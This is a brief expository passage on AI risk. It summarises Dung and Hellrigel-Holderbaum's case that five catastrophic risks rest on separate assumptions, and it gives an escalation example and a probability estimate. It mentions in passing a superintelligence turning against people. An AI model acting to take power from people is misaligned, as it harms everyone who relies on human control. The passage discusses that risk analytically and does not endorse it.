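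Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that their five catastrophic risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. For example, two automated armies could escalate a clash without either having goals of its own, so that risk would remain even if the idea of a superintelligence turning against people were absurd. If each of the five risks had only a 2% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one happening would still be nearly 10%.
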